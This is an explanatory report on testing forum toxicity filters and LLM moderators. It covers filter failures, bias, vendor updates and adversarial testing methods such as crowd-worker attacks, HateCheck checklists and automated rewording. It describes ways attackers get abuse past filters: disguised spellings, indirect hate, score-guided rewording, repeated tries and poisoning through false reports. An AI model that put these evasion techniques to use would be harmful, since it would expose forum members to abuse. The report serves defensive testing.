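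Filters built on LLMs can also do much better on machine-written text than on human comments. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's LLM-based safety classifier, and found an F1 of 85.3% on HateBench but 55.5% on the human comments that Shen and colleagues used. A forum that replaced its human test comments with machine-written ones would overestimate how well its filter works on human comments.

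### Generators change faster than labels

A trained filter learns from labelled examples, which go out of date. CivilComments ends in 2017, so it contains nothing from a modern LLM. HateBench came out in 2025, but its version of GPT-4 dates from April 2024. An LLM can also change while keeping the same name. When Becker and colleagues reran HateBench's prompts on GPT-3.5, they got 455 hateful texts instead of 1,079, and only one of the two jailbreaks still worked.

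HateBench is also too small to train a filter well. It has an average of about 107 hateful texts per group, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its six LLMs have very different styles. A filter trained on it might learn the style of a particular LLM instead of the signs of hate speech.

A new LLM does not always make a filter perform much worse. In the original study, TweetHate scored 0.840 on GPT-3.5 text and 0.824 on GPT-4 text, while Perspective's score fell much more. Frequent releases are therefore a reason to test a filter on text from each important new model, and to collect new training data only if the filter does badly.

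Defenders can also use LLMs to label text. Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 responses by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, with a budget of $15. On a sample of 900 responses that they also labelled themselves, its labels matched theirs 87.6% of the time.

GPT-5-mini's remaining errors were mostly false positives, with 58 harmless texts labeled hateful and 19 hateful texts labeled harmless. On the original HateBench texts, it also scored much higher on texts about Christians (F1 of 0.959) than on texts about Asian people (0.754) or Black people (0.761). A filter trained on such labels could learn the same errors.

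Kath and colleagues describe research in which labelling models trained only to follow instructions tended to miss abuse, while those also tuned for safety tended to label too much text as abusive. Zhang and colleagues had several LLMs label each text, which should reduce the effect of any one model's bias but can't remove a bias they all share.

LLM labels can also distort a comparison between filters. OpenAI's newer moderation model ranked first on every measure when tested on texts labelled by GPT-5-mini. Becker and colleagues suspect this happened partly because both models come from OpenAI. A forum choosing a new filter should have people label at least part of its test set, even if an LLM labels the rest.

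### The end of Perspective

Forums face these changes just as many of them lose their filter, Perspective, which Jigsaw is due to close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. According to its *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day. It helped the *New York Times* triple the number of articles open to comments.

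Researchers also depended on Perspective. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 were mainly critiques. Of the rest, 83 compared Perspective with other filters, 50 used it to study online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate LLMs and 29 used it to remove toxic text from LLM training data. In the last three groups, 140 papers in total, Perspective's errors could directly affect the findings or the models.

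After Jigsaw's unannounced updates, its toxicity classifier rated 49% fewer test prompts toxic and ranked 37 language models differently on a toxicity benchmark. A forum that kept the same threshold through such an update would have started publishing posts it used to remove, without knowing why.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. It gave an abusive word in Hindi a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues also found evidence that it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often while missing implicit hate speech. Replacing Perspective may not remove all of these errors, because some companies used it to filter their LLMs' training text.

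Hartmann and colleagues argue that no existing alternative has both fixed, citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard model name always points to the latest version, so forums could again depend on a model that changes without notice. Classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, but then the definition of abuse depends on whoever wrote the policy, and people seldom keep careful track of policy versions.

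Hartmann and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the replacements for Perspective. They also admit that its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. A closed competitor with no published faults may just have had less scrutiny.

A forum can't reuse its old threshold with a new filter. Perspective normalised its scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which no real forum resembles, and Becker and colleagues found that the best threshold varied substantially between detectors. Until Perspective closes, a forum can score a labelled sample of its own posts with both filters, then set the new threshold to give a similar number of false alarms. After that, it can use Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, but the archive won't include the forum's own posts.

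The forum software Discourse had an official plugin that sent posts to Perspective and flagged the worst for moderators. It could also warn people before they submitted a toxic post, which let anyone trying to evade the filter test each draft for free. In the plugin's support thread, Discourse staff say they are directing customers who used it to LLM-based workflows. These use "decision models" that staff describe as very cheap and include with every hosting plan.

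One forum owner in the thread tried an LLM, Gemini Flash 2.0, and found it inadequate, which left Perspective as the only toxicity tool. Someone replied that this model was several versions old and that the owner should try the current one. That may well be right, but it means the owner has to test the filter again with each new version.

### Policies that moderators can edit

LLMs help defenders most by letting them rewrite a filter's instructions to change how it works. When a forum that uses a trained classifier changes its rules, people have to relabel the training data before the classifier can apply the new rules. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says that this used to take weeks or even months. With an LLM, a moderator edits the policy text and the next decision follows the new version. If users adopt a new code word, for example,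 moderators can add it to the policy the same day.

Willner reports that he built a working labeler, a classifier that follows a written policy, to detect requests for an AI to undress real people in photographs. It took him about an hour, half of it spent refining a solid draft on difficult cases. The model behind it is free to download and answers in under 200 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. By his account, it matches GPT-4o at following arbitrary policies. At that speed, even a small forum could run it on every post.

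Willner co-founded Zentropi, the company that makes the tool, and his example is favourable. He had not tried the labeler on a second set of examples and expected it to be less accurate there. The requests were also easy to recognise, and he notes that the people making them weren't trying hard to disguise them. An hour's work on requests like these is weak evidence of how long it would take to stop people who reword their posts until one gets through.

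Toxicity is also harder to define. Willner says the approach suits categories where people can reasonably agree on what a policy means, and may not suit highly subjective ones. Raters often disagree about ordinary insults, so a forum would probably have to replace "toxic" with a list of specific offences, such as name-calling or threats. Willner adds that leading LLMs tend to classify according to their own safety training instead of the policy they are given. That could cancel much of the benefit for a forum with its own idea of acceptable rudeness.

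Large platforms are nevertheless moving in this direction. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes a tool that uses an LLM to apply each community's rules and will eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator, together with other new tools. Moderators from more than 700 communities have tested it, according to Android Authority, but Reddit says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

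According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit also says that it now acts on hate and violence in English within five seconds of detection and that users' exposure to harmful content has fallen by more than 40%. These are the company's own figures, and exposure can fall while disguised posts still get through. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits LLMs with a drop in adult content on Facebook, from about 0.10% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07% by mid-2026, but that isn't evidence about insults or threats.

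LLM moderators have weaknesses of their own, and attackers can use other LLMs to search for them. Editing the moderator's policy can create new errors, because a sentence added to catch one disguise may cause the moderator to flag harmless posts that resemble that disguise. A forum should keep a set of labelled abusive and harmless posts and run them through the filter after every edit.

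## What failure looks like in a deployed toxicity filter

People who run a forum see only some of its filter's mistakes. False alarms turn up in the review queue every day, but a miss gets there only if a member reports it. A filter can therefore start missing many more toxic posts while the queue looks the same.

### Why flagged posts hide misses

Suppose a forum gets 1,000,000 posts a day and 2% of them are abusive. Its filter catches 90% of the abusive posts (its recall) and flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Then some users reword a tenth of the abusive posts, and 60% of the reworded posts get past the filter, while everything else stays the same.

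| Posts per day | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, flagged | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| Abusive, missed | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Recall | 90% | 85% |
| Precision | 64.7% | 63.4% |

Of the 3,000 misses, 1,200 are reworded posts and 1,800 are plain ones. Misses have risen by half, but precision has dropped by only 1.3 points. If a moderator checked 1,000 random flagged posts a day, chance alone would typically move the measured precision by about 1.5 points.

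Write *b* for the share of posts that are abusive, *r* for recall and *a* for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

With this forum's figures, that simplifies to *r* / (*r* + 0.49). Even if rewording halved recall to 45%, about 48% of the flagged posts would still be abusive.

The flagged posts would also look almost the same if abuse had fallen. If members had written 18,900 abusive posts instead of 20,000 and reworded none of them, the filter would catch about 17,000 and wrongly flag about 9,800 non-abusive posts. A forum that looked only at its flags could conclude that its members were behaving better. Appeals would not correct the mistake, because the number of wrongly flagged posts would not have changed.

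Reports from members are more sensitive. If members report the same share of missed abuse as before, those reports rise by half. A random sample of published posts can also reveal the change, but the sample has to be large. Out of 10,000 posts, about 21 would be abusive before the rewording and 31 after it, and chance alone can produce that difference.

### Disguised words

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a tool called AutoMod for holding back abusive chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it in channels that nobody else could see. In December 2024 and January 2025, their bots sent more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. Raising the setting from its lowest active level barely increased that share, so streamers could do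 little to improve the filter's performance.

Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o disguise 50 offensive fragments with small changes, such as odd spacing, punctuation or spelling. AutoMod caught every unaltered fragment, but only 4% of those altered in certain ways. It did much better on a few very common slurs, which it caught in every altered form except reversed spelling. A moderator who tested the filter with the best-known slurs would therefore overestimate how well it works.

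On a forum, this failure usually shows up as a run of reports about insults that any reader can recognise. It may also show up in the filter's scores, because someone who edits an insult until it gets through may stop at the first version that works, which may score just under the threshold. A forum that removes posts scoring 0.70 or more can count the published posts between 0.65 and 0.70 each week and look for a jump.

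If the number of comments scoring just under the threshold doesn't jump, that is only weak evidence that users aren't evading the filter. Scores bunch there only when each edit lowers them a little, and the misspelled insults that Hosseini and colleagues tried in 2017 scored far below any likely threshold.

### Abuse without abusive words

Abuse can also rely on a stereotype, sarcasm or a coded term that sounds harmless to outsiders. Two of the Twitch datasets consist mostly of such comments, and AutoMod flagged 7% of the hateful comments in one and 6% in the other. When Shukla and colleagues took 110 slur-free offensive comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it, AutoMod flagged all 110.

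Commercial services also miss this kind of abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them with about five million queries. One of its datasets, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements about minority groups that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, Microsoft's service 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. Google's service missed only 35.5% but also flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements.

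Perspective missed hateful statements in ToxiGen partly because its threshold was too high. Its AUC on that dataset was 0.829, compared with 0.792 for Amazon's service, so it was slightly better at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones. It also flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, which left room for a lower threshold. But on a dataset of short, openly offensive posts, it flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have flagged even more. A forum that finds many misses of this kind should check how the missed posts scored before it replaces the filter.

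The researchers also read 1,086 of the misses. Indirect hate accounted for between 19% and 28% of them, depending on the service, and altered spelling for at most 3%. These were ready-made datasets, so the figures don't show how often users disguise hateful posts on a forum with a filter. Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made the services more likely to judge some hateful texts harmless.

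Many researchers still leave indirect abuse out of their tests. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, only 30.4% of which dealt fully with such abuse.

Coded abuse doesn't have to contain any words. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) concerns Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. The Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, overturned both and asked the company to account for emojis in its automated and human moderation. According to Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*, the company has accepted a recommendation to audit the training data behind its hateful-conduct enforcement.

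Members often recognise this kind of abuse at once, so their reports are the best sign of it, provided somebody reads them. In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption joking about suicide. The Oversight Board found that 11 users had reported the post 12 times. Meta's software closed ten of the reports, including all those for hate speech, and sent two to human reviewers, who checked them against the rules on suicide and self-injury and found no violation.

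The post had drawn fewer than 50 reactions, so 12 reports were a lot. A forum that ranks posts by number of reports would put it below a post with 30 reports and a million readers. Dividing reports by views would move it up the queue.

### A missing harm type

A filter's overall recall can look acceptable while it misses nearly all of one harm type. Suppose threats make up 5% of the abuse on the forum with a million posts a day, and the filter stops catching them. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5% and precision from 64.7% to 63.6%. Again, a forum that checks only its flagged posts would hardly notice.

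Shukla and colleagues tested four of AutoMod's filters separately, each on the kind of hate it was supposed to block. The filter for misogyny caught 19.0% of the examples, the one for sexuality and gender 17.5%, the one for race, ethnicity and religion 12.3%, and the one for disability 10.6%. Twitch seems to have removed some messages with slurs before AutoMod checked them, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

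Results within a harm type varied even more. The disability filter caught 44.2% of the hateful comments in a dataset designed to fool classifiers, but only 2.9% of those in ToxiGen. A forum should therefore test each harm type on more than one dataset, covering both open and indirect abuse.

A filter's documentation sometimes describes its gaps. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service lists harassment and hate as categories that work only on text. If a forum sends an image without text, the service returns 0 for both categories, whatever the image shows. Software that treats 0 as "harmless" will publish the picture, though the service has not checked it for either category.

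A forum can look for types of harm that its filter misses by comparing the number of member reports and filter flags for each type. Many forums ask members to choose a reason when they report a post, and many filters attach a category to each flag. If members report threats every day and the filter hardly ever flags one, the filter probably doesn't recognise them. This comparison can't find a new type of abuse that is missing from both the report reasons and the filter's categories.

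### Harmless posts that the filter flags

Posts that quote an insult, discuss it or argue against it use many of the same words as the insult itself. So do posts by people who reclaim a slur by using it for their own group in a friendly or defiant way. Twitch's rules explicitly allow some of these uses. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, and Twitch's AutoMod filter flagged 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. They chose the phrases to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary harmless chat would be much lower.

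Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also read 928 false alarms from the five commercial services to find out what caused them. Replies that argued against hate made up 6% to 9% of them, depending on the service, and dialect accounted for 1% to 7%. Neutral mentions of a group were a larger cause for most services, reaching 27% of Microsoft's false alarms. The researchers thought that 2% to 13% of the posts were actually hateful, so some of the false alarms were errors in the datasets' labels.

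### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (November 2026) reported in *Policy Over Purpose* how nine systems handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for a racist, a homophobic and a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of posts. Four systems were built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four were general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o, and the ninth was Perspective.

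No system agreed well with the communities. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Agreement was lowest for the racist slur, where nearly every system did worse than chance.

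The test was somewhat unfair to the systems. Annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt didn't tell the LLMs to do so. WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, not forum posts. The results for OpenAI's moderation model are puzzling, because Chance and Chang analyse written reasons from it, while OpenAI's guide describes a service that returns only categories and scores. With 100 posts per slur, small differences between systems mean little.

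A forum's filter usually gets the text of a post but no information about who wrote it, even though the same sentence can be affectionate from one person and abusive from another. Editing the prompt helps only a little. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had mostly become more lenient. Chance and Chang suggest sending posts like these to human reviewers, which makes sense for forums with enough reviewers.

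The audit also found that OpenAI's model missed many derogatory uses of the sexist slur. It scored them near zero for hate, so a search just under the threshold would not have found them.

### The Discord bans

A forum can spot false alarms by tracking how many appeals succeed and how many flags its moderators overturn, but this helps only if the forum acts on those numbers. Between May and early July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts for posting harmless pictures. The fault was in an image filter, but a text filter could fail in the same way.

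Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes Discord's explanation of the bug. Discord's systems compare uploads with known harmful material. Because this can produce false matches, an employee reviews each match before Discord takes action. Discord is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but the bug caused it to ban the account instead and stopped the ban from ending automatically. The company said it should have caught this sooner.

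According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's chief technology officer said the platform had mistakenly banned about 200 users in one weekend over grid-like pictures, such as chessboards and game inventories, and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user said Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material.

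Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected roughly one in 24,000 of them, too few to stand out in the platform's overall figures. The company could have found it by counting accounts that were still banned after a reviewer had cleared them. Instead, the fault had lasted about two months when public complaints about the grids drew attention to it. Discord knew that its filter produced false matches and had a review step to catch them. The serious harm came from the software that acted on the filter's output, so a forum should test that software along with the filter.

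### Errors that fall on some groups

A filter that makes few errors overall can still make many of them on posts by the same group of people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) collects the main studies of dialect. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The bias comes partly from the people who label the data. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

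More recently, Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model. On average, it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios compare average scores, not removals. If one dialect averaged 0.10 and the other 0.18, a forum that removes posts scoring above 0.70 might remove few in either. Ghimire therefore puts much of the blame on the threshold, which is chosen by people and turns a difference in scores into a difference in removals.

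Toxicity filters can have very high error rates on statements about particular groups. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues gave Google's service 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, and it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Most of the services they tested often missed hate against disabled people.

Forums rarely know which groups their members belong to, so they usually can't compare removal rates between them. Appeals are a poor substitute, because people who have lost several harmless posts may leave or censor themselves instead of appealing. A forum can take neutral sentences, swap the name of one group for another and compare the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues did this with 34 pairs of terms and found that all five services they tested gave higher hate scores to terms for gay, lesbian and transgender people than to terms for the majority. The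 method tests only the groups and sentences it includes, and it can't detect dialect bias. Attackers can also get abuse about some groups past the filter more easily than abuse about others.

### A sudden change after an update

When a vendor updates its model, a forum's error rates can change overnight even if its members write the same way. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 100,000 texts that other researchers had scored with Jigsaw's Perspective API before September 2020. In 2020, 25,000 of the texts had scored 0.75 or more, but in February 2023 only 5,228 did. After Jigsaw's unannounced updates, about 10,000 prompts drawn from these texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

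A forum would probably see a smaller drop in scores. The original sample had equal numbers of texts from each quarter of the scale, so it included far more high-scoring texts than ordinary posts would. Texts chosen for their high scores tend to score lower on any new model, but this can't fully explain the drop, because the number of texts in the lowest quarter almost doubled.

On a forum, such an update would look like a sudden fall in flagged posts with no event to explain it. A new disguise that spread quickly could look the same. To tell them apart, the forum can keep a fixed set of old posts and rescore them every week. If their scores change, the model has changed. Otherwise, the fall comes from a change in what people are posting. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend the same check for researchers who compare language models.

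Forums need this check even when a vendor says their thresholds will carry over to new models. In 2024 OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* told customers that their existing thresholds should work very similarly with future models. OpenAI's current guide warns that the company plans to upgrade the model continuously and that custom policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

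Replacing people with software can also change a platform's errors suddenly. Meta rolled out more advanced AI moderation in March 2026, and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports employees' complaints that it handles nuance badly, especially outside English. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise may be due to more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the figures don't separate the months before the rollout from those after it.

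Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators on average and catch 10% more violations. An average dominated by English posts can improve while errors in smaller languages increase, so a forum that changes its filter should compare errors before and after for each language its members use.

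## Choosing the attacker and collecting attacks from people and simple programs

A forum testing its filter must first decide whose attacks to imitate. A member who retypes an insult once in anger calls for a different test than a group that runs software against the filter overnight. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies people who attack AI systems by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. On a forum, the main questions are what the attacker can see, how many tries they get and what they want.

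### What the attacker can see

Most forum members see only whether their post stays up. Testers can imitate this by asking people to get posts past the filter with a tool that shows only "published" or "removed". A program that edits a post step by step is of little use here because it needs feedback on whether each edit brought the post closer to the threshold, and most single edits leave the decision unchanged.

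An attacker who can see the filter's score can tell whether a change in wording helped. If the forum rents its filter, the attacker can get the score without the forum's help, because anyone can open an account with the same company. *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes or no and a score for each category, although the model is not public. The service's output is nearly deterministic, so a change in the score is almost certainly caused by a change in wording. Jigsaw published code that gives people feedback as they type, and used it in the public demonstration of Perspective API. A forum that relies on a service like these should test its filter against programs that use the score to guide their rewording.

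If the forum uses a model that is free to download, such as Detoxify, an attacker can run the whole model on their own computer. They can then test as many drafts as they like without risking an account, and calculate how much each word contributes to the score.

Hiding the score does not stop all of these attacks, because a text that gets past one filter often gets past another. For example, Ye and colleagues disguised comments with the help of a BERT model, and some of those comments got past Perspective. A forum with a private filter can skip the tests that require seeing its scores, but it should still try texts prepared against a public filter.

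Testers usually see more of the filter than attackers do. A filter that withstands a program with full access will probably also withstand members typing by hand. If it fails, the forum learns what a skilled attacker could do but very little about what less skilled ones could do.

Some attackers may also be able to change the filter. In slides on NIST's website, Vassilev lists control over the training data among attackers' capabilities. If a forum retrains its filter on members' reports, anyone who files false reports gains a little of that control. Tests with reworded posts can't find this weakness, so such a forum has to check the reports.

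### Tries and aims

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A filter that stops 95% of attempts would let through at least one post from 40% of people who tried ten times, and from 91% of those who tried 48 times. Software can easily make that many attempts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues listed the prices and speed limits of the five commercial services they audited. At those rates, 48 queries would take about two seconds on OpenAI's service and 48 seconds on Perspective. Both are free, and the same number of queries would cost about two cents on Microsoft's service.

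An attacker who has 48 posts in a row removed from a forum should lose their account. If a forum suspends people after a few removals and nobody can query its filter elsewhere, it can test with a handful of tries per person and ignore attacks that need hundreds. The Perspective plugin for Discourse took away this protection by warning authors before they posted.

The attacker's goal determines which texts to start from. Someone with a particular thing to say will reword it until it passes the filter, so the tester starts from a seed comment and changes it. Someone who only wants to hurt the reader can write anything, so a test that starts from fixed seeds would miss most of their options.

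A few attackers may want to cause false alarms, perhaps to make the moderation look absurd or to get opponents removed for quoting an insult. To prepare for them, a forum needs harmless texts that resemble abuse, since a collection of disguised insults won't help with this.

### People who try to break the filter

Researchers can pay people to write attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) at Facebook's AI research lab asked crowd workers for offensive messages that a filter would classify as safe. The filter was a BERT model fine-tuned on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Workers saw its decision immediately, had two tries for each point and could earn up to five points per game.

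After collecting 1,000 successful messages, Dinan and colleagues retrained the filter on them and had the workers attack the new version. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original filter and the latest one. The share of messages that got through fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third. Average scores fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6.

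These scores fit the formula for repeated tries. With two tries per point, the formula predicts 4.67, 2.63 and 1.66 points from the three success rates, slightly more than the workers earned. The workers seem to have learned little from a single refusal, but their second try was about as likely to succeed as their first. At the third round's success rate, 87% of people with ten tries would get at least one message through.

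Dinan and colleagues found profanity in 2.6% of the workers' attacks in the first round and 1.2% in the third, compared with 18.2% of offensive messages that people wrote with no filter to beat. In samples of 100 messages of each kind, the attacks more often used negation (23% against 12%), used figurative language (19% against 11%) or required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). The attacks were also more useful for training. A filter retrained on the ordinary offensive messages had an F1 of 41.8% on the attacks, while one retrained on the attacks reached 67.6% on new attacks.

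Workers also did better when they attacked within a conversation. Dinan and colleagues showed them part of a friendly chat and asked for an offensive reply. The average score rose again to 2.89, even though the filter had been through all three rounds of repair. In one chat, a person who only occasionally cooks says they love reading, and the worker replies "reading the menu doesnt count". That reply isn't rude by itself. Forum posts are mostly replies, so a forum whose filter checks one post at a time should have its testers write replies too.

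The attacks that Dinan and colleagues collected were all abusive messages the filter had missed. Their harmless examples came from polite small talk, which is easy to tell from abuse, so the exercise could not show whether the repaired filter had started flagging harmless posts that sound rude.

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 annotators for four months at £16 an hour and trained them to write hateful texts that a filter would miss and harmless ones that it would flag. The first filter was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Each of the four rounds produced roughly 10,000 texts, after which the team retrained the filter. From the second round on, half the texts were slightly edited versions of other texts, changed to reverse the label, for example by negating an attack or aiming it at the local council. In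 the last two rounds, the annotators took ideas from real hateful posts.

| Round | All texts misjudged | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The totals suggest steady progress, but part of the drop after the first round may come from the method. Half the later texts were small edits that annotators wrote without seeing the filter's decisions, so they were not aimed at the filter in the same way. The share of hateful texts that got through did not improve after the second round, partly because the annotators moved to subtler material. Texts that expressed hostility indirectly made up 15% of the hateful entries in the second round and 29% in the fourth. Across all rounds, the filters missed 46% of such texts but only 18% of threats.

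Subtler texts are also harder for people to judge. When annotators checked texts their colleagues had written from scratch, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. Some of the "misses" in the later rounds are therefore texts that careful readers disagree about.

Vidgen and colleagues report that some annotators raised their success rates by entering the same sentence many times and changing only the group it named. The team banned this because the next filter could easily learn the pattern. The filter also did well on test texts from annotators whose other work was in its training data, but much worse on texts from annotators whose work the team had left out. A filter trained on the writing of twenty people can learn their habits instead of learning to recognise hate. A forum that collects attacks this way should keep a few writers' texts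 out of training and use them only for testing.

The method is expensive because it needs a live filter, trained writers, reviewers and care for people who write hate all day. The texts also don't stay adversarial, because the annotators wrote them to fool particular filters in 2020. A forum that runs them against a current LLM is using a fixed test that was not written to fool that model.

### Hand-written checklists

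A checklist is a set of short texts, written in advance, in which each group of texts tests one ability. The best known is *HateCheck*, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built for English. They drew up 59 candidate tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff of organisations that work on online hate, most of whom had been targets of it, and kept 29. They dropped humour, among other subjects, because the interviewees did not agree on which jokes are hateful.

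Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as direct threats, insults phrased as questions and words with letters missing. The other 11 contain harmless texts that closely resemble them. "I love immigrants", for instance, differs by one word from a hateful text. Röttger and colleagues made most of the texts by inserting each of seven groups into templates, so the results can be compared between groups. Five annotators read every text. If fewer than four confirmed a text's label, the team removed all texts made from the same template, which left 3,728 texts.

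In December 2020 Perspective classified 76.6% of the texts correctly, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5. A filter that flagged everything would have been right 69% of the time, because that share of the texts is hateful. Perspective caught every direct threat, but it correctly classified only 3.8% of the texts that negate a hateful statement and 15.6% of those that quote one to condemn it. It also did poorly on reclaimed slurs, and a recent audit by Chance and Chang found that LLMs still do.

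Röttger and colleagues also tested two BERT filters trained on different sets of tweets. Their scores on held-out tweets were almost equal (macro-F1 of 70.8 and 70.3), so a forum could not have used those scores to choose between them. On HateCheck, one correctly classified 71% of the texts about disabled people and the other 37%. Both did worse on texts about women than on texts about most other groups.

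HateCheck now looks easy, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 on it in *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026). At the paper's recorded price of $1.18 per thousand texts, running the whole checklist costs less than $5. The same model scored 0.897 on test texts from Vidgen's project, and 0.776 and 0.682 on two sets of real social media posts. Those two datasets use other definitions of hate and have noisier labels, which probably explains part of the gap. Paschalides and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen some of these public datasets in training, which would inflate the scores.

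The templates still expose faults that the overall score hides. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four LLMs from Chinese developers, and all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. But when only the name of the group changed, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women, its stated reason was that the hostility was personal or did not target a group, although it had recognised an attack on a group when the same sentence named another one.

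Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gap for women shrank, but by too little to rule out chance. Hy4 also missed more hateful statements about immigrants, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status. It is therefore useful for a forum to add a checklist to the posts it reruns after editing its LLM moderator's policy.

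Filters have improved on other old faults. In 2020, Perspective misjudged 146 of the 173 texts that quote hate to condemn it. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash misjudged 27 of them, the most of any LLM tested.

A checklist's labels also depend on its definition of abuse. All four LLMs misjudged the same 26 texts, and 24 of these abused either individuals or groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected, such as professions. HateCheck labels such abuse as non-hateful, but a toxicity filter should flag an insult to one person. A forum should therefore relabel these texts under its own rules before counting errors.

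Translating test cases also takes work. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and words that merely look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) does the same kind of testing for Southeast Asia. In one set of its results, the best of twelve LLMs caught 96% of direct threats but only 42% of hateful slurs, and one caught no slurs. A filter with a near-perfect score in English may still miss much of the abuse on a forum whose members write in other languages.

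Röttger and colleagues state that the main limit is that a good result shows a filter lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general. The test sentences are short, averaging under nine words, and obvious in meaning. They also never change, while an attacker who sees a post removed will try something else.

### Programs that change letters and words

Software can make that next attempt automatically. One example is ToxicTrap, which Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services published in 2023. Its design separates the four parts of such an attack.

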